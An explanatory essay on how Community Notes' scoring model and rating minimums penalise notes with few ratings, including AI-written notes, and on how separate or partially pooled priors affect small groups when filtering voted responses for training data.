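Community Notes is a fact-checking programme on X, formerly Twitter. Users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, describe the model that decides this. It predicts each rating, 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as

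general average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one political side likes a note, the viewpoint term can account for its ratings, and the note's own score stays low.

Fitting the model means minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the squared size of each term. The penalty weight is 0.15 for the note's score, five times the weight for viewpoints. Wojcik and colleagues wanted the model to explain as much as possible by viewpoint first, and they worried more about showing a bad note than missing a good one.

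As with Bradley-Terry scores, this penalty acts as a normal prior centred on zero. Hold the other terms fixed, and let d be the average amount by which a note's n ratings exceed what those terms predict. The note's score is then

n/(n + s) · d

where s is the strength of the penalty, counted in ratings. In the 2022 version, a note got "Helpful" status at a score of 0.40. If s were 3 and d were 0.5, a note would score 0.31 with five ratings, 0.40 with twelve and 0.47 with fifty.

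The formula in *Birdwatch* leaves it unclear whether the penalty applies once per note or once per rating. A per-rating penalty would lower every note's score in the same proportion. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), which used the published scoring code, explains that the penalty stays constant however many ratings a note has. Notes with few ratings therefore get systematically lower scores.

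The programme also has outright minimums. In 2022 the model excluded notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, which left 7,088 of 15,368 notes. It then removed raters whose early ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had scored poorly. This second step cut about half the remaining raters and ratings. People who often disagreed with the consensus therefore lost all influence on the scores, which is a heavier discount than any prior applies.

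*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures. (This Miller works on Community Notes and is not the one who proposed sorting by the Wilson bound.) In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful and at least five to become Not Helpful. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings.

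### AI-written notes with few ratings

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, though only people rate them. Li and Bakker ran one such program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. The program could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later. They got a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all judged the AI notes more favourably, yet fewer of them became Helpful:

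| Notes compared | AI notes that became Helpful | Human notes that became Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% |

The gap disappears among notes with at least thirty ratings. That comparison is imperfect because Helpful notes appear publicly, which may attract more ratings. Comparing notes written at about the same time avoids this problem but covers only 102 AI notes.

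Li and Bakker also rescored notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which left about eight ratings per note. Only about 2% of the notes then became Helpful, whether a person or the program had written them. Li and Bakker attribute the drop to the smaller number of ratings.

The number of raters isn't the whole explanation. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), AI-written notes had a median of 12 raters and human-written notes had 23, but 14.1% of the AI-written notes became Helpful, compared with 9.0% of the human-written ones. Notes that people and AI wrote together had a median of five raters, and 1.8% became Helpful. About three quarters of the posts with a joint note had no other kind of note, so when the joint note didn't become Helpful, readers usually saw no note.

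The minimum also affects which notes get written. The Community Notes team runs its own AI writer, which produced 52% of Helpful notes in June 2026 while using 22% of all ratings. Part of this efficiency comes from a model that predicts which posts will get a Helpful note. Miller and colleagues explain that a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, so the model skips some posts with small audiences. The AI writer may also delete a note after just three ratings if another model predicts with high confidence that it will fail.

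These choices save volunteers' time, but they leave little evidence about notes on posts that few people see. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed using human ratings to improve AI writers, and the team now trains one of its writing models on what people have found helpful. Posts that never get ten ratings add few clear verdicts to that training.

### Separate priors and their drawbacks

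One possible remedy is to give each group its own prior, but this helps only if the group's approval rates differ from the rest. In the example with two languages, both have the same distribution of true rates, so the smaller language's own prior would also be Beta(8, 2), and a response with three favourable votes would still score 0.846.

If the smaller language had a mean approval of 90% and the same prior strength, a response with three favourable votes would score 0.92, and even a response with no votes would pass the 0.85 cutoff. If its mean were 70%, the same three-vote response would score 0.77, and a response would need ten favourable votes to pass.

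This is also the main objection to separate priors. The same three votes give an estimate of 0.92 in one language and 0.77 in another because of how people voted on other responses. If the priors are right, these are the best estimates of approval. But someone whose response fails because other responses in the same language got low votes has reason to complain, especially if those votes reflect harsh voters and not poor responses. The complaint is stronger when the groups are kinds of people.

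More accurate estimates can't settle that complaint. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) distinguish predicting preferences for new responses from combining the views of people who disagree. A better prior can help with prediction, but deciding how much influence each language should have on the trained model is a problem of combining views.

Separate priors are also noisier. If the smaller language has only twenty responses with three votes each, its average approval has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. With a prior strength of ten, a response with three favourable votes out of three passes the cutoff if the estimated mean is at least 0.805. If the true mean is 0.8, the unanimous responses are nearly as likely to all pass as to all fail.

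Partial pooling reduces this noise by pulling each group's mean toward the overall mean. The weight on the group's own average has the same form as in Fogliato and colleagues' estimates:

v/(v + e²)

Here v is the variance of true means between groups and e is the standard error of this group's average. Suppose the groups' true means have a standard deviation of five points. The language with twenty responses then gets a weight of 0.44, so an observed average of 90% becomes a prior mean of about 84%, and a response with three favourable votes scores 0.88. With two hundred responses, the weight would be 0.89 and the prior mean 89%. The method needs enough groups to estimate v, and it only partly answers the objection about judging responses by their group.

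### More votes, or several priors

Of these remedies, only extra votes add information about the responses themselves. In the example, 55% of the smaller language's responses have three favourable votes out of three. If the team asks one more person about each of those, about 85% will get a fourth favourable vote, which raises their score to 0.857. The share of the language's responses that pass then rises from zero to 46%, for 55 extra votes per hundred responses.

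Community Notes tries to direct votes to where they are scarce. Its *Needs Your Help ranking* describes a tab that shows contributors posts whose notes need more ratings, with the aim of getting people with different perspectives to rate each note. Since March 2025, a note that meets the standard for Helpful also waits for more ratings if the separate model for its topic has too few for a confident result. Volunteers can still ignore such notes, so a team that needs votes in a small language may have to pay for them.

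It also helps not to count missing votes against a response. One Community Notes rule marks a note Not Helpful only if at least three raters from each side of the viewpoint scale have judged it, so missing votes from one side can't count against the note as they do in Polis. X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit based on its past success, but the main 14-day calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings.

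Another option is to get more information from each rating. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) propose a model meant to need fewer ratings. They point out that the current Community Notes model gives all raters equal influence after accounting for ideology. A model that gave some raters more influence would need its own check of whose feedback it discounts.

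Recalculating the scores under several priors takes very little work and shows whether the result depends on the choice of prior. With a prior mean of 0.8 and a cutoff of 0.85, a response with three votes, all favourable, passes if the prior strength is 9 or less and fails if it is 10. Few teams could estimate the strength that precisely. In the language with twenty votes per response, a response needs 18 favourable votes at any strength up to 20, so uncertainty about the strength within that range doesn't change which responses pass.

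### A short audit

Before using the scores, a team can make a few calculations for each language, topic or other group. The prior's share of a score is m/(m + n), averaged over the group's responses. The team should also count the responses that the cutoff drops, noting how many had no votes against them, and then repeat the count under other reasonable priors. With a prior mean of 0.8, the two languages give these results:

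| | Twenty votes each | Three votes each |
|---|---|---|
| Prior's share of the score, m = 10 | 33% | 77% |
| Dropped, m = 5 | 64% | 45% |
| Dropped, m = 10 | 64% | 100% |
| Dropped, m = 20 | 64% | 100% |
| Dropped with no votes against, m = 10 | 0% | 55% |

The last check is how far responses move in the ranking when the prior changes. In a combined list of both languages, a response with three favourable votes out of three ranks directly between those with 17 and 18 out of 20 at all three prior strengths. Because its rank is stable, whether it is kept depends on the prior only when the cutoff is fixed. If the two languages had equally many responses, a team that kept the top half of the list would keep every unanimous response from the smaller language under all three priors, but a team that kept only the top 15% would keep none of them. The second team would need more votes in that language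 to find its best responses.

Outsiders can run the same audit on both public systems. Community Notes publishes its ratings and scoring code, which would allow a comparison by language or topic. Huang and colleagues released their participants' votes and the code that selected the principles.
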